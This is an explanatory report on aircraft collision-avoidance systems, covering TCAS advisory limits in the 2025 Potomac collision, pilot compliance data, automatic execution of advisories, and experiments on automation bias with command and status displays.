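TCAS gave the crew of PSA Airlines Flight 5342 a TA about 20 seconds before their jet collided with US Army PAT25, but it never issued an RA. Wagner (2026) presented this sequence to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. TCAS suppresses all RAs below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The jet was already below the limit, so the system worked as designed.

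The jet's crew could do little with the TA because the airline had adopted the FAA's ban on manoeuvring on a TA alone, as the NTSB (2026) noted in a presentation on human performance. The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter, which was on a different radio frequency. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Its crew believed they had the jet in sight, and they missed part of an instruction to pass behind it because of a blocked transmission.

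At higher altitudes, pilots can wait after a TA because an RA will normally follow if the danger grows. Below 900 feet, no RA will follow, so the TA is the last warning the crew will get from TCAS. Training pilots to treat a TA as a first warning and wait for an RA therefore works badly below that height.

Wagner described the limits as a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts. Another reason for them is the danger of hitting the ground. This is a strong argument against orders to descend, which TCAS suppresses slightly earlier, below about 1,100 feet. It is a weaker argument against orders to climb, because pilots regularly practise breaking off a landing. However, some aircraft in landing configuration cannot climb fast enough to follow such an order.

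Investigators simulated the encounter with ACAS Xa on the jet and RAs allowed down to 300 feet, and the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 percent. At a typical approach rate of 700 feet per minute, an airliner takes about 50 seconds to descend from 900 to 300 feet, so the change would allow RAs during about two-thirds of the time it now spends below the limit. Wagner gave no figure for the extra needless RAs, so it is hard to say whether the new limit would be a better compromise. With the present limits, ACAS Xa would have given the crew a TA 8 seconds earlier than TCAS did.

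The investigators also simulated a helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft that was still in development. In the simulation, ACAS Xr cut the risk by more than 50 percent without any change to the jet's limits.

Better information might have helped even without an order. Since 2020, aircraft in most controlled American airspace have had to broadcast their satellite-derived positions, but they don't have to carry a receiver for other aircraft's broadcasts. The jet had no such receiver. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a collision-avoidance system using these broadcasts could have given the crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The crew could have used that time to find the helicopter and question the controller.

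The final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts the installation and use of these receivers at the top of the list. The proposals on collision avoidance include:

- lower limits for RAs in ACAS Xa
- traffic symbols that show which way the other aircraft is heading
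- spoken alerts that give its position, such as "two o'clock, high, two miles, descending"
- further work on ACAS Xr

The NTSB can only recommend these changes, and the FAA decides whether to require them. The investigators also placed much of the blame on the FAA, finding that it had let a helicopter route run directly beneath an approach path without adequate separation and had failed to act on data showing repeated close encounters.

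### Other reasons for silence

TCAS can also fail to issue an RA because it can't detect the other aircraft. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet were flying toward each other at the same altitude over Mato Grosso in Brazil. Both had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. This prevented the Boeing's TCAS from detecting the Embraer and put the Embraer's own TCAS on standby, so neither crew received an RA. The aircraft collided. All 154 people on the Boeing died, while the Embraer managed to land. ACAS Xa now warns the crew if the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

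Aircraft fairly often fly with TCAS unable to issue RAs. EUROCONTROL found that TCAS was out of service on about 1.4 percent of flights in the busiest European airspace. It was set to give only TAs on another 0.6 percent, probably in most cases because the crew had selected the wrong mode. A crew with TCAS on standby may notice that the traffic display is empty, but the display looks normal in TA-only mode.

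An RA can also end before the danger is over. If the aircraft descends below the altitude at which TCAS stops issuing RAs, or TCAS loses track of the other aircraft, the RA ends without the words "clear of conflict". Pilots have to notice that the announcement is missing, which is much harder than responding to one. They should then keep looking for the other aircraft and ask the controller for help.

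### Orders with no aircraft behind them

TCAS occasionally issues an RA against an aircraft that isn't there. Technicians testing a transponder on the ground may make it report the altitude of an aircraft flying overhead, whose crew then see a "ghost" on their display. When military aircraft fly in close formation, their replies can overlap, causing TCAS to decode the wrong altitude. A fault can also make TCAS track its own aircraft as an intruder at the same altitude and position.

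An RA caused by self-tracking has no TA before it, but some RAs against real threats also come without one, so a missing TA doesn't show that an RA is false. EUROCONTROL says that pilots have no way of recognising a false RA in flight, and expects them to follow it and report it to the controller.

Following a false RA usually does little harm. A false order to climb that lasted 25 seconds, the average for RAs in the European data, would lift a level aircraft by about 460 feet. That is less than half the distance to the next level, but enough to trigger an RA for an aircraft flying there. Prevention has to happen on the ground, where technicians can shield the antenna, work in a closed hangar, or set an altitude at which no aircraft flies. The ICAO amendment that admitted ACAS Xa also contained a provision to reduce false alerts.

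Interference can have the same effect. On 1 March 2025, a month after the Potomac collision, several crews approaching the same Washington airport received TCAS alerts when no other aircraft was nearby. Later that month, Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing that the Navy and the Secret Service had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment in the radio band that TCAS uses, despite earlier FAA warnings. If he was right, the tests produced false advisories that the crews had a duty to follow.

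An attacker could also forge signals. On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), published a security advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS. European researchers and defense agencies had reported them to CISA, according to the security company Cyble. An attacker could use the first to make false aircraft appear on cockpit displays and might be able to trigger RAs, according to Net Services Group (2025), which reproduced the advisory. Its severity score is 6.1 out of 10. The second could let an attacker switch off RAs altogether on aircraft whose transponders predate a newer technical standard. Tenable's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025) gives it a score of 7.5.

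Cyble rates the risk of anyone exploiting either weakness as low, but says that one of them has no fix. This is presumably the one that produces false aircraft, since a newer transponder should remove the other. A forged RA moves the aircraft only if the pilots obey it, so the attack is more reliable when pilots follow RAs consistently. If an attacker switches RAs off instead, the crew won't receive one when they need it, and they may not realise that RAs are off.

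Interference with satellite navigation can also stop TCAS from issuing RAs, although TCAS hardly depends on satellites. False satellite signals can set off the ground-proximity warning even at cruising altitude. That warning takes priority over an RA, so TCAS cancels any RA in progress and issues no new ones until 10 seconds after the false warning ends.

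## How often pilots obey, and aircraft that fly the manoeuvre themselves

Pilots have had a clear duty to follow RAs since 2003, but in Europe they fly only about half of them correctly. The best evidence is a EUROCONTROL radar study of one year of flights. It found that eight seconds after the RA, crews were following either 38 or 55 percent of RAs, depending on the definition of "following".

### A year of European radar data

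*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used twelve months of radar recordings from core European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It compared each order, as recorded in RA downlink messages, with the aircraft's later vertical speed. It excluded RAs shorter than 8 seconds, which may end before a pilot can respond, and this left 1,176 initial RAs. Of these, 144 were "monitor vertical speed" orders, which the study couldn't assess because the downlink message omits the forbidden speeds.

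Their original approach, Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed the RA requires. A response counts as "followed" if the aircraft has reached that speed, within a margin. The response is too weak if the aircraft has fallen short, opposite if it is moving the wrong way, and excessive if it has overshot. Method B, added in 2021, accounts for what the aircraft was doing when the RA came.

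| Method and time after the RA | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | not separated | 34% | 4% |
| Method A, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | not separated | 17% | 11% |
| Method B, 8 seconds | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Method B, 12 seconds | 54% | 28% | 6% | 1% | 11% |

The 12-second figures cover only RAs that lasted at least 12 seconds. At that point, about a third of the responses still counted as too weak or opposite to the RA under Method A.

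The 34 percent figure has caused the most alarm. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of controllers' associations (IFATCA), repeated it as the share of RAs in which crews manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Most of those crews probably did not, since Method A records only which way the aircraft is moving, not whether the pilot has begun to correct it.

If an airliner is climbing at 2,500 feet per minute when its crew hears "level off, level off", a pilot who gives exactly the standard response waits 5 seconds and then reduces the climb rate by about 480 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the order, the aircraft is still climbing at about 1,050 feet per minute, so the response can't count as compliance under Method A. Michalski and Drozdowski examined the "opposite" responses to level-off orders and found that most were late. In one, the crew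 took more than 20 seconds to comply and still passed the other aircraft with 952 feet of vertical separation.

Method B asks how far a pilot with the standard response could have got by the time of measurement. For an order to climb, the vertical speed that the aircraft must exceed after 8 seconds is:

target = the smaller of (v + 3 × 483 − 300) and 1,200

Here v is the vertical speed in feet per minute when the RA came, negative in a descent. The pilot has 3 seconds left after the reaction time, and accelerating at a quarter of a g adds 483 feet per minute each second. The 300 is a tolerance for radar errors. An aircraft that was descending at 1,000 feet per minute therefore only has to be climbing at about 150, while Method A requires 1,200. Under Method B, a response counts as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction by more than the tolerance.

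Method B is the fairer test of obedience. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, though they say only recordings from the aircraft can settle this. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends Method B to its members. Even by Method B, 45 percent of RAs were flown incorrectly after 8 seconds, but in about two-thirds of those cases the aircraft was moving toward the required speed too slowly.

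The timing is also uncertain. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) explain in *What's going on up there?*, an article about the study's first edition, that an RA may occur up to 3 seconds before the radar picks it up. The "8 seconds" can therefore be as many as 11, which makes pilots seem to respond faster than they did. The controllers' tracking software has the opposite effect, because its estimate of vertical speed lags behind the real one.

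### Slow to level off, reluctant to climb

Crews were following about 43 percent of level-off orders after 8 seconds and 63 percent after 12, as measured by Method A. Many of the failures were therefore delays. *The assessment of pilot compliance* mentions a common belief that pilots put off levelling until they reach a standard flight level, which would explain some of the delays.

By contrast, crews were following about 24 percent of orders to climb or descend after 8 seconds and 26 percent after 12. Under Method B, the figure is about a third at best. Most crews who had not reacted early evidently did not react later. Of the 35 crews that had not responded to an order to climb after 8 seconds, 20 still had not responded four seconds later, 2 had started to go the wrong way, and the RA had ended for the other 13.

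Crews obeyed least often when they were in level flight, as the two jets near the Canary Islands were. Thirty-eight aircraft in level flight received an order to climb or descend. After 8 seconds, only two crews were following the order, and 24 had not measurably responded. The sample is small, and some of the RAs were brief. But some reluctance would not be surprising, because a crew in level flight has to leave its assigned height to obey, whereas a crew told to level off often only has to stop climbing or descending a little early.

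Obeying a reversal matters more, because the first order has already failed. Crews flew two of the five reversals in the sample correctly, one too weakly, one too strongly and one in the opposite direction. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the fix in version 7.1 depends on crews obeying reversals.

Airline crews complied more often than others. By Method B, they were following 59 percent of RAs after 8 seconds, compared with 51 percent for cargo crews, 41 percent for military and other operators, and 40 percent for business aircraft. Whether the aircraft was registered in Europe made no significant difference.

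### Whether it made flying less safe

Michalski and Drozdowski found no statistically significant loss of safety. They compared vertical distances at the closest point of approach in encounters where the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and 1 nautical mile horizontally. Among crews ordered to descend, as classified by Method A, those who followed the order passed the other aircraft at an average of 407 feet (four cases), those who responded too weakly at 295 feet (twelve cases), and those who responded in the opposite direction at 60 feet (two cases). This is the expected pattern, but it rests on few cases.

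For climbing aircraft told to level off, the pattern was reversed. "Opposite" responses left the aircraft an average of 872 feet apart, compared with 615 feet for correct ones. Many of these crews were about to level off at their assigned height anyway, so the RA was probably unnecessary and a late response did no harm. The difference therefore doesn't show that disobedience is safer.

Poor compliance is not new. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an earlier study in which 64 percent of pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 23 percent moved in the opposite direction. At most 13 percent, then, complied fully. Some of the pilots who moved in the opposite direction may have been flying by sight with the other aircraft in view. The studies' methods differ too much for a comparison to show whether pilots have improved.

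Newer compliance figures are hard to find. Airlines hold better data than the radars provide, because their flight recorders show the moment of the RA and the pilot's response, but airlines seldom share the results. IATA pools recordings from participating airlines. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) counts 2,434 RAs in them between January 2017 and October 2021 and gives their frequency and altitude, but no compliance rate. IATA's *SIRM Insights* describes a later analysis, for April 2022 to March 2024, that suffered from low participation. IATA planned to add Method B to its airlines' data dashboard in 2025, which should eventually produce better figures. As of early December 2026, neither IATA nor EUROCONTROL appears to have published a newer overall rate.

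### What pilots report

The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons, but EUROCONTROL had already asked about them in a voluntary survey. The survey covered the five years to 2017 and drew 3,800 replies from 90 countries. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that 36 percent of respondents had experienced an RA in that time. About 15 percent of those pilots had at least one RA that the crew did not follow, or did not follow as commanded. Allowing for pilots who had several RAs, the report estimates that crews fail to follow about 11 percent of RAs.

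The survey's estimate is far below the radar figures, probably because pilots who respond too slowly or too gently believe they have complied. By Method B, crews had not responded or had gone the wrong way in 10 percent of cases after 8 seconds, which is close to the survey's estimate. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that pilots ignore or contradict an advisory much less often than they follow it too slowly or too gently.

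The most common reason for not following an RA, in 45 percent of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft and chose to rely on that. Another 15 percent of the RAs ended before the crew could respond, and in 11 percent the aircraft was close to the ground. The analysts considered about 38 percent of the failures legitimate, but only 14 percent fall under ICAO's exception for the safety of the aircraft. The other 24 percent involved very short RAs, closely spaced runways, and false or incorrect RAs. Counting false RAs as a legitimate reason is questionable, since pilots cannot recognise one in flight.

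Of the RAs that pilots reported not following, 46 percent occurred below 3,000 feet. In the European radar data, only 3 percent of the initial RAs that required a change of vertical speed occurred that low. The two samples cover different traffic, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pilots knowingly disregard low-altitude RAs much more often than others. This does not explain the weak responses at cruising height, where the radar study found compliance no better.

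### Which failures a rule can cure

A rule works best against a conscious choice, such as a pilot's decision to trust his own eyes over TCAS. The European rule already forbids this, but some pilots still did it after the rule changed. On 20 November 2011, a controller who had trouble reading the height labels on his radar cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend toward a Thomas Cook 757. The Finnair crew had the other aircraft in sight and kept descending against an RA to climb. The Thomas Cook crew, who had correctly begun to descend, then had to reverse into a climb. The rule is sound for this kind of failure but needs enforcement, and airlines can check their own flight recordings for violations.

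The precedence rule was written to tell pilots what to do when a controller's instruction conflicts with an RA, but it does not guarantee that they will do it. On 10 June 2011, over Switzerland, the crew of a small Hahn Air jet received an RA to climb and then followed a controller's clearance to descend. They passed 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally from a Germanwings Airbus. Both pilots were experienced managers at the company, whose procedures told them to follow the RA, and the investigators could not explain why they had not. *TCAS RA Survey* describes both incidents but does not give a figure for how often pilots fail to follow an RA because of a controller's instruction.

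A rule can require pilots to react within 5 seconds and forbid them to wait deliberately for the next flight level, but startled pilots need practice to react faster. The survey found that pilots tend to react better to real RAs if their instructors do not warn them before an RA in training. Training was also uneven. Airlines practised the rarer crossing orders only about 30 percent of the time, and about 5 percent of pilots whose crew did not follow an RA reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

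A rule helps least when a pilot misreads an RA, because the pilot is already trying to obey. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe pilots who began to move in the wrong direction and mostly corrected themselves within seconds. Clearer wording can help, as the change to "level off" did, and so can familiarity with every order. On 14 October 2016, two Dash 8 turboprops met near Sudbury in Canada, and one captain manoeuvred against an RA to maintain vertical speed. The aircraft came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same height. The captain's simulator training had probably never included that order. His company's procedures also permitted the manoeuvre, so a better company rule might have helped too.

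Distrust is the hardest to measure, because a pilot who doubts an RA may respond weakly. *Game theoretic modeling* argues that frequent false alarms, combined with pilots' own goals, lead to behaviour that is bad for the system as a whole. *Pilot non-conformance to alerting system commands*, an older simulator study by Pritchett and Hansman, found that pilots agreed with alerts more often when the display was consistent with the alerts. A rule can require pilots to act despite their doubts, but removing the doubts takes fewer needless RAs, which is one of the main promised benefits of ACAS Xa.

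### Three remedies in a simulator

In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) of Georgia Tech tested some of these remedies with airline pilots. The pilots flew simulated arrivals into Dallas–Fort Worth in busy traffic, with an air traffic controller giving instructions and a complete version of TCAS on board. The researchers urged them to use their best judgement, a looser instruction than the European rule.

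The pilots complied fully in 68 percent of the runs, but on average they complied for 96.6 percent of the time an RA lasted. Most lapses may have been short. If all the non-compliance fell in the other 32 percent of runs, it took up about a tenth of the RA on average, or less than 3 seconds of a typical 25-second RA. The average could also include a few runs in which a pilot ignored the RA altogether. Counting any lapse as a failure therefore gives a much lower compliance rate than measuring the time spent in compliance.

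Pritchett and Fleming compared three interventions:

- Changing the traffic display had no significant effect.
- A training programme was effective.
- Letting the autopilot fly the RA increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the order was a crossing climb.

The training result is the most useful for the problem at Überlingen. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes a programme that exposed pilots to conflicting information from TCAS and the controller. Afterwards, they complied with RAs more often in such conflicts. Neither crew over Überlingen had practised this. A simulator can't show how long the improvement lasts, which matters because a pilot may go years between real RAs.

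The failure of the new display is less conclusive. It shows that one set of changes did not help, and other designs might.

### When the autopilot obeys

Some Airbus aircraft can fly an RA without the pilot touching the controls. On these aircraft, TCAS connects to the autopilot and to the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer. When TCAS issues an RA, the autopilot switches to a special mode and flies the required vertical speed. If the autopilot is off, the pilot follows the flight director by hand.

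Airbus presents the function, and a second one that reduces the number of RAs in crowded airspace, as responses to EUROCONTROL's compliance figures. IATA and EUROCONTROL add that pilots no longer have to change modes during the manoeuvre and are less likely to overreact, which is also more comfortable for passengers. The autopilot also avoids the 5-second delay while pilots overcome their surprise.

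The pilot remains in charge. The crew must monitor whether the autopilot is holding the commanded speed and, if it isn't, disconnect it and fly the manoeuvre by hand. They can also disconnect it because they disagree with the RA, although the rule forbids them to disobey for that reason. If the pilot does nothing, the function makes the aircraft follow the RA instead of staying on its path.

The radar data can't show how much the automatic function improves compliance in service, because the study did not separate aircraft that had it from those that didn't. Crews of the Airbus A320 family were following 61 percent of RAs after 8 seconds by Method B, compared with 54 percent for crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900, but the difference may have other causes.

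Simulator experiments give a better idea. Pritchett (2014) reports in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* that pilots in an earlier study let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83 percent of runs. They generally disconnected it when the RA was confusing and conflicted with the controller's instructions. Compliance with crossing climbs fell, probably because such orders are confusing.

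*Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion. Automatic execution improved compliance overall, but pilots switched it off in some of the same situations where crews flying by hand had historically disobeyed. Automation works well against slow or clumsy flying but less well against disagreement, because a pilot who disagrees can still take over.

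It also created a new difficulty after the conflict. The manoeuvre had replaced the autopilot's earlier settings, and pilots had trouble remembering which modes they had been using and what speed or altitude the controller had assigned. The mode the autopilot selected afterwards was not always suitable for returning to the clearance.

### A system that takes control

The US Air Force has gone further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which keeps fighters from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's position and path with a terrain map. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that when the system detects an imminent impact, it prompts the pilot and takes temporary control if the pilot doesn't respond. A better warning would not help a pilot who has lost consciousness in a hard turn. Defence Blog notes that pilots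 can override the system.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their goals in an unusual order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose. If the system pulled up whenever the ground was close, it would spoil their manoeuvres, and they would soon want it switched off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until after an attentive pilot would normally have pulled up. It can wait this long because it doesn't need to leave time for a pilot to react. TCAS does, which is part of the reason it gives needless alerts.

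The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which gives this count, is undated, so the present total may be higher. An earlier AFRL article listed 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. There are few saves, but each is fairly strong evidence that the system works, because a fighter diving at a hillside with an unconscious pilot has little chance of missing it, whereas two aircraft separated by TCAS might have missed each other anyway.

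Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such accidents. The laboratory is assessing its own product, and the 98 percent figure describes what the system can do, which may differ from its record in service.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than TCAS. Terrain doesn't move and engineers can map it beforehand, whereas TCAS has to avoid another aircraft, whose crew must manoeuvre in the opposite direction and may be receiving instructions from a controller. A closer comparison is the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), which also takes control of a fighter, but to avoid other aircraft, mainly in training exercises. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a combination of the two systems and projects savings of 34 aircraft and 25 pilots over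 15 years. That is the manufacturer's forecast, and AFRL's count of aircraft and pilots actually saved covers only Auto GCAS.

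## Experiments on displays that give orders and displays that give information

Unlike Auto GCAS, most systems leave the decision to a person, so their designers have to choose whether to give that person an order, like an RA, or information about the situation, like a TA. An order is usually expected to save time when it is right but do more damage than a status display when it is wrong.

The damage comes mainly from automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. People can also reject good advice because a machine gave it, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

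### What a wrong order costs

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, compared the two kinds of display in a simulated air-defense task. Participants identified aircraft using an imperfect aid that gave them status information, a recommended identification, or both. The aid's errors hurt performance more when it made recommendations than when it gave only status information. A likely reason is that people with only status information still have to work out the identification and may notice that something does not fit, while a recommendation lets them skip that step.

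Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar drawback in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, where participants decided which targets to engage. When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. With the more reliable aids, a wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, perhaps because participants had stopped checking aids that were usually right. With the less reliable aids, both kinds of error reduced accuracy.

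*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports the experiment closest to a cockpit emergency. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches during which ice could form on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The simulator moved and shook as an iced aircraft would.

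The location of the ice matters because a stalled wing and a stalled tail need nearly opposite recoveries. A pilot who treats one as the other can make the stall worse. The aids were right 70 percent of the time.

When the information was accurate, both displays helped. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid at all, and the loss was particularly large with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, whose team included Sarter, give the stall rates:

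| Information | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid, accurate | 18% |
| Aid, inaccurate | 89% |

These rates combine the two displays, so they show how much harm wrong information does but not how much more harm a wrong command does. They also show that the aid was not reliable enough to be worth having. If 70 percent of cases had the lower rate and 30 percent the higher one, pilots with an aid stalled about 39 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for pilots without one. At the same stall rates, the aid would have had to be right about 83 percent of the time for pilots with it to stall no more often than pilots without it.

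The pilots also had little chance of catching a mistake. In a survey for the same project, 93 percent of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by sight, but pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit.

The two publications give different advice based on the experiment. Sarter and Schroeder favour status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues think a command display may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. Their advice does not settle which display to use when there is little time and a wrong action would be disastrous.

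The three experiments together support the expectation that wrong orders do more harm than wrong information. They give weaker support to the expectation that correct orders help more than correct information, because they showed only that people were faster or better with correct aids than with no aid.

### Where one display overtakes the other

How often an aid must be right before an order works better than a status display depends on how much the order helps when it is right and how much it hurts when it is wrong. In an invented example, people with plenty of time succeed in 95 percent of cases after a right order and 20 percent after a wrong one. With a status display, they succeed in 85 percent of cases when the information is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. People with little time have less chance to interpret the status display or question an order.

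| Display and time available | Success when the aid is right | Success when it is wrong | Average if the aid is right 60% of the time | Average if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, plenty of time | 95% | 20% | 65% | 87.5% |
| Status, plenty of time | 85% | 50% | 71% | 81.5% |
| Command, little time | 95% | 10% | 61% | 86.5% |
| Status, little time | 65% | 40% | 55% | 62.5% |

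With plenty of time, the status display is better at 60 percent reliability and the command display is better at 90 percent. The two are equal at

reliability = L / (L + G)

where G is the command display's advantage when the aid is right and L is its disadvantage when the aid is wrong. Here G is 10 points and L is 30, so the command display overtakes the status display at 75 percent. With little time, G rises to 30 points while L stays at 30, and the crossover falls to 50 percent.

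These averages count every failure equally. If a failure after wrong advice were five times as bad as any other, L would count five times as much, and the crossover would rise to 94 percent with plenty of time and 83 percent with little time. The case for orders is therefore stronger when time is short and weaker when wrong advice has severe consequences. For TCAS, a needless RA usually causes only a small change in height, which keeps L low.

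The formula also assumes that people treat reliable and unreliable aids the same way, but the targeting experiment by Rovira and her colleagues gives reason to doubt this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research that found more errors from automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the example with plenty of time, if trust in the 90 percent aid halved the success rate after a wrong order, from 20 to 10 percent, the average would fall by only one percentage point. An aid can therefore perform well on average even if its users have almost stopped catching its mistakes.

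### Following an algorithm's identification

More recent experiments have mostly studied recommendations without a status display for comparison. They show how readily people give up their own identification of a target when a machine gives a different one.

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten real ones, each with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested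 or still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate of changing was 20 percent among those who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with some knowledge, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

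But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. The participants also had little reason to trust their own identifications, and almost nothing to lose by taking the advice. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would have given 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those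 in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also did much better in practice, getting 77 percent correct against 52 percent for the civilians. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

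Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 percent of rounds, according to the same study. This would mean that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice. But the figure is probably inflated, because it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. It is based on 516 rounds for the cadets, which is almost the number of easier rounds in which they received any advice from the algorithm (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent is about 519). A cadet who answered correctly, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected its advice.

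Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they had been told, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

A simulation of drone strikes produced much higher rates of switching. In the first of two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.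 They could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 72 percent to 54 percent. These figures imply that they reversed roughly 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they could still tell to some extent when they had been right. They were also less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

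Whether this was "overtrust" depends on what the participants could know. They did not know that the robot's answers were random, received no feedback, and were on average only 55 percent confident in their first answers. If they thought the robot was about as good as they were, then each was equally likely to be right when they disagreed, and changing their answer about half the time was not foolish. The experiment is better evidence that people will follow an adviser whose quality they cannot judge, even when deciding whether to kill.

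In all these identification tasks, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. This probably made them more independent than people who receive the recommendation first, as pilots do with an RA. The participants already had an answer to defend and could easily see when the advice disagreed with it.

### Adding reasons or a confidence figure

TCAS does not give pilots the reasons for its orders or a figure for how confident the computer is. A designer could include either with an order to try to make errors easier to catch without slowing the response.

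In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested both additions with 131 university students. In each of 200 missions, the students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area while a clock counted down. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and conditions along the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time.

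In half the missions, the students saw only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. In the other half, they also saw the conditions it had taken into account and their predicted effects on both vehicles, which in effect added a status display to a command display. With this fuller explanation, they were better at telling right advice from wrong, made correct decisions faster and found the work less demanding. They had more to read, but the explanation also included some calculations they would otherwise have had to do themselves.

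Explanations don't always help people catch an aid's errors. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two of their group's earlier studies in which fuller explanations made people more inclined to agree with the aid. Most of the improvement came from accepting more correct advice rather than rejecting more wrong advice. In another team's experiment, fuller explanations made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong.

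About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. Seeing this made no overall difference to their accuracy. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. The confidence label changed how willing they were to follow the aid but did not help them see which recommendations were wrong.

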